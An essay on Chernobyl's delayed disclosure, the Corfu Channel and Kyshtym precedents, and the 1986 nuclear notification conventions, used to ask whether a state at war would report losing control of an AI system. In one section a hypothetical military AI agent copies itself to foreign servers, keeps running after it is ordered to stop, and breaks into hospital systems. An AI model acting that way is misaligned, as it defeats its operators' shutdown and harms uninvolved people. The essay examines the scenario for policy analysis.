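# Chernobyl's delayed disclosure, the nuclear accident conventions, and whether a state at war would report a loss of control over AI

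## What it means for a state to report an accident

International law requires states to warn one another about certain accidents. The best-known rule is in the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), or Early Notification Convention. It requires a state whose nuclear facilities release radioactive material to immediately notify any other state that the release may harm. Governments adopted it five months after the explosion at the Chernobyl power plant, which the Soviet Union did not disclose at first.

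Such a duty is easy to accept between friendly neighbours, but much harder when a state has lost control of something dangerous and a treaty obliges it to warn people in a country it is fighting. The same problem now arises for artificial intelligence, because companies and armed forces run AI systems that could escape their operators' control and do damage abroad. Would a state at war report such a loss of control? Nuclear accidents provide about seventy years of evidence on how governments behave in similar situations.

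Reporting an accident takes four steps, and it can fail at any of them:

1. Someone inside notices. An operator or an engineer sees that something has gone wrong and recognises it for what it is.
2. The government learns of it. The news travels up from the plant, the unit or the company to people who can speak for the state.
3. The government tells others. It sends an official message, a notification, to the states at risk or to an international body. A press statement is not a notification.
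4. The others believe it, at least enough to act on it.

A government that says nothing may be hiding an accident, or its own officials may not have told it yet, and outsiders usually can't tell which. Outsiders can also discover an accident through their own instruments or spies, which is called independent detection. Fear of being found out this way is one reason for a government to report first.

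### Why hours matter after a reactor accident

A working reactor holds large amounts of radioactive elements, which form as its uranium splits. Metal cladding around the fuel, a steel vessel or pressure tubes, and, in most designs, a thick concrete building keep them in. If the core overheats or explodes and these barriers fail, the elements that boil off easily, especially iodine and caesium, escape as gas and fine dust. Heat lifts this cloud, and a wind of 30 kilometres an hour carries it about 700 kilometres in a day. Rain washes the material to the ground, so an area where it rains can end up more contaminated than a dry area much closer to the plant.

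The protective measures are simple, but they only work if people take them in time. Radioactive iodine collects in the thyroid, and children are the most vulnerable. A tablet of stable iodine fills the thyroid first if people take it shortly before the radioactive cloud arrives or within a few hours afterwards, but does little a day later. Staying indoors with the windows shut helps while the cloud is overhead. Food controls leave a little more time. Cows that graze on contaminated grass soon give contaminated milk, so farmers have to bring them indoors, or dairies have to stop deliveries, before anyone drinks it.

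A neighbouring state with good instruments can measure the radioactive material that has already arrived, but not what is still on the way or whether the reactor is still burning. The Early Notification Convention therefore requires the state where the accident happened to report more than the fact of the accident. It must also share what it knows about the quantity, composition and height of the release, the weather forecast, its monitoring results, the protective measures it has taken, and the cause and likely course of the accident. No one else can supply much of this information, and some of it is also what an enemy would want to know about a damaged power plant.

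### The duty to warn before 1986

Before Chernobyl, no worldwide treaty obliged states to report nuclear accidents. The closest thing to a general rule came from a case about sea mines.

On 22 October 1946, four British warships sailed through the Corfu Channel, a strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. The destroyer Saumarez struck a mine in Albanian waters, and the destroyer Volage struck another while towing her. Britain counted 44 dead and 42 injured. The two countries were at peace but on bad terms. An Albanian battery had fired at two British cruisers in the strait that May, and Britain sent the four ships in October partly to test how Albania would react.

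In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it had known about the mines and warned nobody, even though the court never established who had laid them. The judges based this duty to warn on general principles rather than on the 1907 Hague treaty on naval mines, which applied in wartime. Those principles were "elementary considerations of humanity, even more exacting in peace than in war", freedom of navigation, and every state's obligation not to knowingly allow acts on its territory that violate the rights of other states.

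The phrase about humanity implies that these considerations still apply to a state at war, since they could not be less exacting in war if they did not apply at all. It also implies that they demand less in war than in peace. The judges did not need to decide how much less, because the incident before them took place in peacetime.

Much of the judgment concerns whether Albania knew about the mines, which it denied. The Court held that a state asked to explain an unlawful act on its territory cannot simply plead ignorance, but that control of the territory does not by itself prove knowledge. The judges therefore turned to circumstantial evidence, and gave Britain more latitude in using it because a victim can seldom get direct proof from inside another state's borders. Albania kept a close watch on the strait, and the minelayers must have worked for at least two hours, passing within about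 500 metres of the shore. On a moonless night in January 1949, the Court's experts had a blacked-out motor ship sail past a monastery where Albania had kept a lookout post, and they saw and heard it clearly. The Court also counted Albania's later silence about the mines as evidence. After British minesweepers cleared the field in November 1946, Albania complained to the United Nations about the minesweepers but made no protest about the mines.

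The Court also found that Albania had time to warn the British ships, because the lookouts had reported them almost two hours before the first explosion. That would have been enough time even if the mines had been laid only the night before, which might have made a general notice to all shipping impossible. The journal note *Corfu Channel Case* records that Krylov, the Soviet judge, dissented from the finding that Albania was responsible.

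It is debatable how far a ruling about mines applies to reactor accidents, since an accident is not unlawful in the way that secret minelaying is. But the ruling's humanitarian grounds fit a reactor accident well enough, and so does the idea that a state that knows of a danger to others has a duty to tell them.

Eight years later, in September 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a Soviet nuclear weapons plant near Kyshtym, in the southern Urals. The Soviet Union did not officially admit the accident until June 1989, nearly 32 years later. The Los Angeles Times, in *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*, relayed a report by the Soviet news agency Tass that a chemical explosion had released 2 million curies, compared with 50 million at Chernobyl, and had left a radioactive trail 105 kilometres long and 8 to 9 wide. Tass said the accident had been kept secret because the plant was military.

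The Soviet authorities plainly knew about the Kyshtym accident, since they moved more than 10,000 people out, but they failed to disclose it. Tass called the evacuation urgent, while Sky History's *Kyshtym disaster* says it took two years and that the residents never learned exactly why they were moved. By Tass's measurements, the radioactive trail ended well inside the Soviet Union, so no neighbour detected it and forced disclosure, and no neighbour had much of a claim to a warning.

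Outsiders pieced the story together badly. Zhores Medvedev, a dissident Soviet biochemist, brought the accident to public attention in *New Scientist* in 1976, according to Sky History, though the Los Angeles Times dates his first account to 1972. When American nuclear safety officials visited the Soviet Union in 1978, they showed their hosts a newspaper article about the accident and asked about it several times. The hosts said they knew nothing, according to a paper by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They may have been telling the truth, since secrecy about a weapons plant can keep information from a government's own civilian experts as well as from foreigners.

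That October *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), an internal CIA memo to the agency's director, dismissed a massive explosion in a waste store as "a scientifically incredible event" and judged Medvedev's writings greatly exaggerated. Medvedev was right, at least about the cause. After almost 25 years, *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster*, a study by Soran and Stillman from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, still treated the affair as a puzzle. The 1989 admission settled what had exploded but left the toll uncertain. Tass reported no casualties, while Soviet sources in the CIA's files had spoken of hundreds of dead.

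The memo also advised against publishing an unclassified account, because Americans were then arguing fiercely about nuclear power and waste storage and the agency did not want to be drawn in. *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957* (Rabl, 2012) claims that the CIA had a clear picture by 1960, from informants and aerial photographs, and withheld it to protect the young American nuclear industry. That is hard to reconcile with the memo, which got the cause wrong in 1978, unless the agency knew where the contamination lay but not how it came about. Either way, the Soviet Union's main rival knew that something serious had happened and preferred not to publicise it, so independent detection does not guarantee that the public is told.

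The first international text on when to report a radioactive release came in January 1985, when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body that promotes and inspects civilian nuclear power, published its *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (INFCIRC/321). Experts from 19 states, including the Soviet Union, had drafted them at a meeting in May 1984. An event was reportable if radioactive material had crossed a border, or might do so, and could matter for radiation safety on the other side. Neighbouring states were to name contact points that could be reached day and night, test the lines often, agree on a language in advance and have a procedure for verifying any notice they received. The drafters had evidently considered whether a warning would be believed, as well as who would send it.

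None of this was binding. The guidelines were meant for neighbouring states that wished to make arrangements, and they had weaknesses even for them. In practice, they advised a state to notify its neighbour "forthwith" if the plant's emergency planning zone, the surrounding area with prepared emergency measures, extended across the border. Such zones reach some tens of kilometres, so a plant deep inside a large country would never meet this condition, however far its cloud travelled. The experts also advised that a neighbour acting on a notification should not normally protect its people earlier or more strictly than the state with the accident protected its own. That is sensible when governments are candid, but if the state with the accident is slow to protect its own citizens, following the advice delays protection in neighbouring states too. The guidelines were fifteen months old when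 the Chernobyl reactor exploded.

### Loss of control over an AI system

People who write about international rules for AI already look to the nuclear precedent. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites the Early Notification Convention along with treaties on civil aviation and safety at sea. But applying the nuclear precedent to AI requires knowing what event a state would report, and there is no agreement on that.

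Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, compared definitions of "loss of control" and found that they differ over how capable the AI has to be and whether people can ever get control back. Their own scale runs from deviations, which do some harm but are fairly easy to contain, through "bounded" cases, which people can stop only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost, to a "strict" loss of control as final as human extinction. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the definition of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". This falls towards the severe end of the scale. The *Safety Security Framework* (2025) defines loss of control more loosely, as humans losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify,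 or shut down a model".

The looser wording is better for a duty to report, because a warning that is required only once recovery has become ruinous or impossible comes too late to be of much use. Loss of control is therefore best defined as a situation where the people responsible for an AI system can no longer reliably direct, limit or stop it, even if they later regain control.

Suppose an army's cyber unit uses an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own, to break into the enemy's railway network. To keep working, the agent copies itself onto rented servers in other countries. The unit then orders it to stop and cancels its passwords. The copies the unit knows about shut down, but others keep running, and some get into hospital computers on both sides of the front. Nobody ordered an attack on hospitals. The unit's commander has information that the hospitals urgently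 need, but sharing it means admitting to the railway operation.

Any country with an air filter and a radiation counter can detect a large release from a reactor, and the mix of elements points to the kind of source. The AI agent in this example leaves log entries and network traffic on other people's machines, which may look like any other break-in. The hospital may discover an intruder without being able to tell whose it is, whether it is an AI, or whether anybody still controls it. Gruetzemacher calls verification very challenging, though he thinks catastrophic cases might be easier to spot than small ones. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues from the research institute RAND, found that detection relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. A government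 that hides a loss of control therefore runs less risk of exposure than the Soviet Union did in 1986. If it does report one, it can offer little proof, and its enemy may take the report for an excuse.

A private company may also know about an accident before its government does. The Soviet state owned its reactors, so the operators who saw the first alarms worked for the state. Private companies build most of the leading AI systems, and their engineers will often be the first to see trouble. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested a set of reporting criteria on ten AI incidents and variants of them. It points out that a developer may see the dangerous event, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), without seeing the harm, which happens on somebody else's systems. Yet by the paper's reading, the EU's AI Act and California's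 law on frontier AI in most cases require a report only once there has been harm. A company can therefore know of a serious danger before it has to report it. Officials who do receive a report may not understand it. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, concluded from two tabletop exercises that policymakers know far less about the subject than the laboratories do.

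This gap also matters legally. In the Corfu Channel case, Albania's duty to warn depended on what its authorities knew, and the Court inferred their knowledge from the close watch they kept on the strait. A government that keeps no such watch on its AI companies could plead ignorance more convincingly than Albania did. If the armed forces run the system themselves, the government doesn't need a company to report to it, but the reporting rules may not apply either. The framework that Gomez and colleagues tested leaves existing legal exemptions in place, and the one case of military targeting among their ten incidents fell outside its scope.

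## Chernobyl, April and May 1986: who knew and who was told

At first the Soviet government could also have pleaded ignorance, with some justification. At 01:23 Moscow time on Saturday 26 April 1986, the fourth reactor at Chernobyl, about 130 kilometres from Kyiv, exploded during a safety test. The test was meant to show whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps for the less than a minute it took the diesel generators to start. The reactor became unstable at low power. When an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, the graphite tips of the control rods briefly intensified the reaction, and steam blew the reactor apart. The ruins kept releasing radioactive material long afterwards.

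### The first weekend

The first reports of the accident understated it. *Władze Związku Sowieckiego wobec katastrofy czarnobylskiej* (Dworaczek, 2020) uses Communist Party documents to trace what the leadership heard and when. The engineer running the test, the chief engineer and the plant's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, all maintained that the reactor was intact and that water tanks had exploded. They also reported far too little radiation, because their dosimeters could not measure higher levels. A secret notice published by the Wilson Center (1986) still put gamma radiation around the third and fourth units at up to 1,000 microroentgens a second (3.6 roentgens an hour) at eight o'clock on Sunday morning. A day later, Soviet leaders heard a figure of 1,000 roentgens.

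The Energy Ministry in Moscow passed on the plant's version. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), the National Security Archive's collection of translated Soviet documents, summarises the ministry's first report, which claimed that firefighters had put out the fire by 3:30 a.m. and that the core was cooling. The report also relayed the Health Ministry's opinion that there was no need to evacuate the nearby town of Pripyat. Mikhail Gorbachev had led the country for 13 months. In an interview twenty years later, he recalled a 5 a.m. call telling him that there had been a major accident and fire but that the reactor was intact. By Dworaczek's account, the prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, heard at six and then phoned Gorbachev. Gorbachev called a special meeting of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, but only for Monday.

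Other reports that Saturday morning, some from the army, were more worrying. Before noon Ryzhkov appointed a commission under a deputy premier, Boris Shcherbina, and its members reached the plant during the day. Some flew over the reactor in a helicopter and saw the damage. General Vladimir Pikalov, who commanded the chemical troops, drove into the plant grounds to measure the radiation himself. At about seven on Sunday morning the commission told Moscow how bad things were, and Shcherbina decided to evacuate Pripyat, with Ryzhkov's approval. Buses had already driven there overnight. The evacuation began at 14:00, more than 36 hours after the explosion, and moved over 44,000 people in about three hours.

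Until then the people of Pripyat had received no instructions. Vladimir Gubarev, the science editor of *Pravda*, later complained in a secret letter to the party's Central Committee that the radiation situation in the town was clear within an hour, but that people did not know what to do and local officials were paralysed without orders from Moscow. Some people on the spot therefore understood the danger a day before the government acted on it.

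Early on Sunday afternoon the Central Committee received another report, from Yuri Izrael, head of the state weather and environment service. His measurements showed heavy contamination of the air. The wind was carrying the contamination in all directions, and he predicted that other countries would notice.

Soviet leaders' ignorance can therefore explain about the first 30 of the 68 hours of public silence. For the remaining 38 hours, the leadership knew the accident was serious, and for most of that time it also had a written warning that foreigners would find out.

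### Monday in Sweden

At 07:30 on Monday 28 April (09:30 in Moscow), the operations manager at the Forsmark nuclear plant, north of Stockholm, heard that a radiation detector had reacted to an employee's shoes. The Swedish sociologist Rolf Lidskog wrote in the Kyiv Post in 2026 that the plant raised its alert level about an hour later and sent some 800 people to an assembly point ten kilometres away. Reports from 1986 give the number as 600, and Time magazine puts the first warning at 9 a.m.

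The staff suspected their own reactors. They searched for a leak and found nothing unusual inside the buildings or in the air from the chimneys, but the ground outside was contaminated, which meant people were picking up radioactive material outdoors. There had also been a false alarm at Forsmark on 6 March, less than eight weeks earlier.

Forsmark alerted SSI, Sweden's radiation protection institute, at about 10:00. SSI's *Chernobyl* (1986) says the institute's emergency task force met at 10:30. Shortly afterwards it learned of abnormal readings at the Studsvik research centre, 200 kilometres down the coast, and colleagues in Finland and Denmark confirmed abnormal readings there too. A leak at Forsmark was unlikely to explain readings across such a wide area.

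Sweden's defence research institute, which ran a network of air filters for detecting secret nuclear tests, heard about the supposed leak at Forsmark at 12:15 and immediately analysed a fresh filter from Stockholm. The mix of radioactive elements pointed to a reactor rather than a bomb. Each morning the institute also received a calculation of where the air over its stations had come from. That day's air had crossed the Baltic republics, Belarus and Ukraine, which ruled out every Swedish reactor and left five Soviet sites, including Chernobyl. SSI had this result at about 13:00, so the Swedes then knew that the accident was at a Soviet reactor, but not which plant. Jensen and Lindhe, in *Monitoring the fallout*, recall that suspicion fell first on Ignalina in Lithuania, which is much closer to Sweden than Chernobyl is.

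Sweden may not have been the first country to measure the fallout. *Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident* (Christensen, 1986), a news agency story from Monday evening, quoted a Swedish radiation official as saying that Finland had found even higher concentrations on Sunday, though the word "Sunday" is in brackets and was apparently added by the reporter. The story doesn't explain why Finland had not published such readings, and one remark by a foreign official is weak evidence that anyone in Helsinki understood them on Sunday. Finnish instruments may simply have recorded the fallout before anyone looked at the data. This happened in Sweden, where some of SSI's 25 permanent monitoring stations registered a rise on Sunday, 27 April, but SSI only began to collect their data systematically on Monday morning, after the alarm at Forsmark.

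The Scandinavian governments then asked Moscow for an explanation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Cite Local Officials’ Misjudgment* (1986), Swedish officials asked whether a Soviet nuclear plant had leaked, and Soviet authorities said no. *Time* reports six hours of denials before the television announcement at 21:00 Moscow time. The denials would therefore have begun at 15:00, when SSI learned where the air had come from.

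| Moscow time | Swedish time | Monday 28 April |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | 07:00 | Time of the radiation reading later quoted to the Politburo |
| 09:30 | 07:30 | A detector at Forsmark reacts to an employee's shoes |
| about 12:00 | about 10:00 | SSI hears of the alarm |
| 12:30 | 10:30 | SSI's task force meets |
| 14:15 | 12:15 | The defence institute hears of the alarm |
| about 15:00 | about 13:00 | SSI learns that the source is probably a Soviet reactor |
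| about 15:00 to 21:00 | about 13:00 to 19:00 | Soviet officials deny an accident |
| 21:00 | 19:00 | Soviet television announces the accident |

### Did Sweden force the announcement?

Many accounts say that Swedish pressure made the Soviet Union admit the accident. *They didn't want to believe that the irreparable had happened*, a Belarusian article, claims that the admission came only after Sweden threatened to go to the IAEA. The record of the Politburo meeting on Monday, 28 April, makes that doubtful.

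The National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986) is a nearly verbatim record of the meeting. Vladimir Dolgikh, the party secretary responsible for energy, described the accident, and Gorbachev asked what to do with the information. Dolgikh wanted to finish containing the radiation first. Gorbachev disagreed: "We should issue a statement quickly, we must not delay." Several others supported him. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, asked for wording that would not cause "excessive anxiety or panic". At the end of the meeting, the Politburo decided to prepare and publish a press announcement.

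The record of Monday's meeting gives no starting time, but the meeting must have come after 09:00, because Dolgikh quoted a reading from that hour. Tuesday's meeting began at 10:30, according to the diary of Politburo member Vorotnikov (1986), in *April 29, 1986 Politburo Session Notes*. If Monday's was also in the morning, the leaders made their decision before Sweden had any reason to ask Moscow about a reactor. If it was in the late afternoon, they could have known of the Swedish inquiries.

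The remarks at the Politburo meeting suggest the earlier time. No one mentioned Sweden or any foreign inquiry. Anatoly Dobrynin, until recently the ambassador in Washington, argued that the Americans would notice the explosion and the cloud anyway. The Russian text, the Gorbachev Foundation's *Внеочередное заседание Политбюро ЦК КПСС* (1986), also uses the future tense. That would be an odd argument to make if Sweden had already inquired. The published text may be incomplete, so the missing reference to Sweden isn't conclusive, but the evidence favours the view that the decision to publish came before the inquiries.

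The Swedish discovery could still have affected the timing. The decision in this record sets no deadline, and officials who wanted to delay might have done so if no one abroad had been asking. But the effect may have been small, because the formal minutes, as cited by Dworaczek, also assign the announcement to that evening's television news. Those minutes could, however, have been completed later that day, after the inquiries arrived.

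Sweden and its neighbours probably had more effect on what Moscow told other governments. On Monday Gromyko suggested informing friendly states that had bought Soviet reactors, and Gorbachev answered that the Soviet public came first. The published decision includes no message to foreign governments. On Tuesday the leadership approved messages to them. Dworaczek attributes the change to the inquiries and to the realisation that the accident had become an international matter.

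If the Politburo did meet in the morning, Soviet officials spent the afternoon denying an accident their leaders had already decided to announce. The officials who answered Sweden may have been lying or waiting for permission to speak. Or, like the hosts of the American visitors who asked about Kyshtym in 1978, they may not have known. Viktor Chebrikov, the head of the KGB, told the Politburo that only "a small circle of people" knew of the accident.

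The prospect of discovery seems to have influenced Soviet leaders more than the discovery itself. Izrael predicted on Sunday that the accident would be discovered, and Dobrynin used that prospect as an argument for disclosure on Monday. The fallout from Kyshtym had stayed inside the country, so Soviet leaders had no such reason to speak and kept quiet for decades.

### Why the leadership kept quiet

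Ignorance and false reports from subordinates are the best-documented reasons for the delay. Even on Monday, Dolgikh told the Politburo that the crew had followed regulations and that hydrogen had probably exploded. He said the cloud had spread 60 kilometres, while Ryzhkov said it had reached Vilnius, nearly 500 kilometres away, the day before. Medvedev (1986), a Central Committee secretary, wrote in his notes on the meeting that the information was alarming but rather scanty, and that it turned out to give a false picture of the scale. Dolgikh did not describe the situation as "catastrophic" and the reactor as practically destroyed until Tuesday.

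Fear of panic is also on record, in Gromyko's remark and Gorbachev's later admission, as is Dolgikh's wish to get the accident under control before talking about it. Officials in many countries would recognise that temptation, but it is a bad reason to wait, because neighbours most need a warning while the release is still going on.

Habits of secrecy are harder to trace to a particular decision. Silence about nuclear accidents was normal practice, so no one needed to order a cover-up on Saturday morning. Chebrikov's remark shows how few people had heard of the accident by Monday, and Gubarev blamed secrecy, among other things, for needless deaths among the firefighters.

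The idea that prestige motivated the secrecy of the first weekend is mostly an inference by later writers. Dworaczek suggests that the nuclear industry may have held information back to protect its reputation for safety, and that Gorbachev may have left the matter to Ryzhkov to keep his own name away from it. The documents record concern for the country's image later, in May, when the leadership was deciding which foreigners to let in.

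Historians and witnesses still disagree about how much of the delay was due to deliberate secrecy and how much to bad information. Alla Yaroshinskaya, the Ukrainian journalist who copied the Politburo's secret protocols in 1991, describes deception from the very beginning. Dworaczek thinks secrecy is only part of the truth and gives more weight to misleading reports from the plant's managers. His explanation fits Saturday well, but it doesn't account for the silence towards neighbouring countries after Sunday afternoon, because by then the leaders had approved the evacuation of a whole town and received Izrael's report. Yaroshinskaya's case is strongest for the weeks after the announcement.

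### From the announcement to Gorbachev's speech

The statement on Monday evening had four sentences, which RFE/RL's *Breaking The News* gives in English. They said that there had been an accident at Chernobyl, one reactor was damaged, measures were under way, the injured were getting help, and the government had set up a commission. The statement did not mention the evacuation, the deaths or the radiation, and gave no advice on precautions. It was the twenty-first item on the television news. One Ukrainian newspaper printed it between the football results and a chess tournament. A teacher in Kyiv told Christensen's agency by telephone that most people there had known nothing until the broadcast.

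That same evening Poland, though a Soviet ally, had to ask the Soviet government for information. Its deputy prime minister, Zbigniew Szałajda, reached Ryzhkov by phone. Ryzhkov confirmed an accident at a nuclear plant but could not or would not say more.

Official messages followed on Tuesday 29 April. The National Security Archive's *Protocol #1* (1986), the minutes of a new crisis group under Ryzhkov, records three approved texts, for the press, leaders of capitalist countries and leaders of socialist countries. The press statement disclosed two deaths, an evacuation and some release of radioactive material. According to Dworaczek, the version for foreign governments added that radiation was spreading in several directions and exceeded permitted levels, though not enough to require special protection. Soviet citizens, who lived closest to the danger, did not get that information. The foreign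 governments did not learn which radioactive substances had escaped, or how much, although Soviet specialists could have provided estimates.

The IAEA heard from Moscow on Tuesday too, according to its spokesman. Andronik Petrosyants, head of the state atomic energy committee, later insisted that he had informed the agency as soon as he knew. He attended the crisis group's meeting on Tuesday, but national television had reported the accident the night before. Unless the spokesman was mistaken, either Petrosyants delayed telling the agency or he, an official responsible for contact with it, learned of the accident no earlier than the public did.

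On 1 May the traditional parades went ahead in Kyiv and Minsk. In 2006 Gorbachev said that the leadership had still lacked full information and feared panic in a city of millions, and he called the decision a grave mistake. Dworaczek writes that on 1 May the crisis group also sent Soviet journalists to report that life near the plant was normal. It also postponed a press conference until it had the necessary details.

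On 5 May the party secretariat decided to brief ambassadors from socialist countries regularly and those from other countries only occasionally. Fallout had already reached non-socialist countries, including Sweden.

At the press conference on 6 May, Shcherbina told about 500 reporters that local experts had misjudged the accident. "We have nothing to keep secret about," he said. The officials took ten questions in 70 minutes and allowed no follow-ups. They said that 204 people had gone to hospital, 18 of them with heavy radiation exposure. According to the crisis group's secret protocol of the same day, 3,454 people were in hospital and 367 had radiation sickness. Many of the 3,454 may have been there only for examination, but 367 is still well above the 204 announced publicly.

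Two days later, another secret protocol recorded that the Health Ministry had raised the permitted radiation dose for the population tenfold, and up to fiftyfold in special cases. The number of people in hospital passed 10,000 on 12 May and then fell sharply. Yaroshinskaya concludes that the new limits caused this drop. The timing fits, but the passages she quotes do not include an order to discharge patients under them.

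Gorbachev spoke on television for 25 minutes on 14 May, 18 days after the explosion. He gave figures for the dead and injured, and called for an international conference and a stronger IAEA. Time's *Soviet Union Gorbachev Goes on the Offensive* also described the speech as a counter-attack on the country's critics. He later said he had waited because he needed a more precise analysis. That is a fair reason for delaying a detailed explanation, but the government could have given people simple advice about milk and staying indoors much sooner.

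### What the silence cost

Most of the fallout would have come down even without the secrecy, but because of it people lost the chance to take protective measures in time.

Iodine is the clearest case. By Dworaczek's figures, Poland gave it to 18.5 million people, 10.5 million of them children. In the Soviet Union he found distribution only in Pripyat and in Bryansk, where civil defence initiated it. The crisis group did not order more iodine to be produced until 7 May, too late to protect anyone from the first cloud. Between 1991 and 2015, doctors diagnosed about 16,000 thyroid cancers in people who had been under 18 at the time of the accident. Some of these would have occurred without Chernobyl, and a warning would not have prevented all the rest. But iodine and a quick ban on local milk would have been cheap precautions. The agricultural authorities reported on 8 May that milk in several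 districts was unfit to drink.

Radioactivity also reached Soviet republics further away. On 23 May Lithuanian scientists described its levels in air and food as "dangerous to the health of the population", according to the Wilson Center's *Preliminary Report on Radiation Levels in Lithuania Following the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). Ryzhkov had mentioned the cloud over Vilnius to the Politburo nearly four weeks earlier.

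In Sweden the missing warning probably did little direct harm to health. The authorities never recommended iodine or staying indoors, even once they understood the situation, and most dairy cows were still in their winter sheds. Lidskog cites an estimate of about 300 additional cancer cases over many decades, and reports that Sweden discarded 27,000 of the 36,000 reindeer slaughtered in 1986. But the fallout caused those losses, and a warning from Moscow would not have stopped the rain from depositing it on northern Sweden. A call on Sunday would have spared Forsmark the search for a nonexistent leak and given SSI an extra day to prepare its advice to farmers. An earlier warning would have helped Poland more, since it was closer and did hand out iodine.

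The Soviet government also lost credibility. It reported two deaths, which was correct for the first day, but American intelligence analysts agreed that the number was "preposterous". On Monday evening a Western diplomat in Moscow had already taken the announcement itself as a sign of a high death toll. A government that has hidden earlier accidents cannot expect other states to believe it when it gives an accurate number, and those states may plan for something worse.

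Sweden's radiation protection institute, SSI, published its results as they came in and received as many as 2,000 calls a day. It found that revised estimates and a confusing mix of measurement units made people suspicious despite this openness. Unlike people in Kyiv, though, Swedes could compare SSI's figures with those of other laboratories.

Jack Matlock, an adviser on the staff of the US National Security Council, called Moscow's handling of the accident a "PR fiasco", but warned his superiors that exploiting it too much could alienate Europeans and drive Gorbachev into a corner in later negotiations. He still thought the United States could benefit indirectly. A government deciding whether to admit an accident has to expect its rival to look for an advantage in it, even in peacetime.

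### Blix's visit and the meeting in Vienna

Hans Blix, the Swedish lawyer who headed the IAEA, was the first foreigner the Soviet leadership used to repair its credibility. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, recommended inviting him, arguing that Blix was "objective" and that his visit would make it easier to turn away experts from other countries. The crisis group planned his programme closely. Blix visited from 5 to 9 May, got permission to go to the accident area, and saw it briefly from a helicopter. He then gave a reassuring press conference.

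Dworaczek regards this as a propaganda success for the Kremlin and thinks that Blix, whose agency existed to promote nuclear power, could hardly have acted otherwise. That interest is a reason to be cautious about his reassurances. But he also came home with Soviet commitments to send the IAEA radiation readings from seven stations, one of them less than 70 kilometres from Chernobyl, and to present a detailed report on the accident to the agency's member states. By June the Soviet ambassador in Stockholm had also promised to tell Denmark, among others, about every future problem at a nuclear plant, according to a Danish press report translated in JPRS (1986).

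To prepare the report, the leadership had to examine its own experts. At a Politburo meeting on 3 July, Gorbachev complained that scientists and ministers had been telling the leadership for 30 years that everything was safe, and expected to be looked up to as gods. He said the ministries and research centres had escaped all control. The staff had caused the accident, but its scale was due to the physics of the reactor, according to notes published by the National Security Archive (1986). *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session* (Chernyaev, 1986) also records Gorbachev saying that "nothing was ready" when the reactor exploded, neither civil defence nor the medical services. Decades of false assurances about the danger help to explain why the leaders so readily believed the first reports.

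The public heard a simpler version on 19 July, when the Politburo blamed gross negligence, announced that it would try those responsible and raised the death toll to 28, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Blame Atom Disaster on Negligence* (1986) reported.

The review meeting took place at the IAEA in Vienna from 25 to 29 August. A Soviet delegation led by Valery Legasov, a nuclear scientist who had served on Shcherbina's commission, presented a long technical report and answered questions from foreign specialists. Four months earlier, the Soviet government had announced the accident in four sentences on the evening news. Other countries could now use the Soviet data in their own work. Australia's atomic energy commission, the AAEC, could rewrite the preliminary assessment it had published on 9 May.

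The account was still selective. It emphasised the operators' violations more than the reactor's design, although Gorbachev had told the Politburo in July that the design explained the scale of the disaster. The IAEA's safety advisers largely accepted the Soviet version in 1986, but in 1992 they placed much more of the blame on the design. More than a dozen reactors of the same type were operating in the Soviet Union, so neighbouring countries also needed to know about the design. Foreign instruments could detect that a reactor had failed, but other governments still depended on what Moscow chose to tell them about the causes.

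## The two conventions of September 1986

Government experts agreed on the texts of two treaties on nuclear accidents ten days before Soviet specialists explained the Chernobyl accident to foreign colleagues in Vienna in late August 1986. IAEA member states adopted both treaties on 26 September. One was the Early Notification Convention, and the other was the Assistance Convention, which deals with asking for help and giving it.

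### From Tokyo to Vienna

The leaders of seven large industrial democracies happened to be meeting in Tokyo in the second week after the explosion. On 5 May they issued a statement that every country with nuclear plants was responsible for promptly giving full information about accidents. They criticised the Soviet Union for failing to do so and called for a convention on reporting. In early May Australia also proposed two agreements, one on notification and one on emergency help. Gorbachev took up both ideas in his television speech of 14 May.

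A week later, on 21 May, the IAEA's board decided to call in government experts. Experts from 62 states met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August under a Dutch ambassador, van Gorkom, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), which includes a record of their last session. They started from drafts by the agency's staff. The board commended the resulting texts to member states on 22 September. A special session of the General Conference, which includes all member states, opened on 24 September and adopted both conventions on 26 September.

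The United States, the Soviet Union and 48 other countries signed at once, as the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. A state usually signs a treaty to show that it intends to join, and its obligations begin when it ratifies. But Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway signed the Early Notification Convention without requiring ratification. The treaty needed the consent of only three states, so it entered into force thirty days later, on 27 October. The Assistance Convention took until 26 February 1987, partly because many states needed to pass legislation first. The United Nations treaty series lists the states whose consent brought it into force as Norway, the Soviet Union, and the Soviet republics of Ukraine and Byelorussia, which had their own seats at the UN.

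### Why it went so quickly

Much of the work on the conventions had already been done. The IAEA had its 1985 guidelines on reporting releases and a companion set on mutual assistance. The United States had proposed conventions on both subjects in 1981, but its expert recalled that other governments had not been ready for them until Chernobyl.

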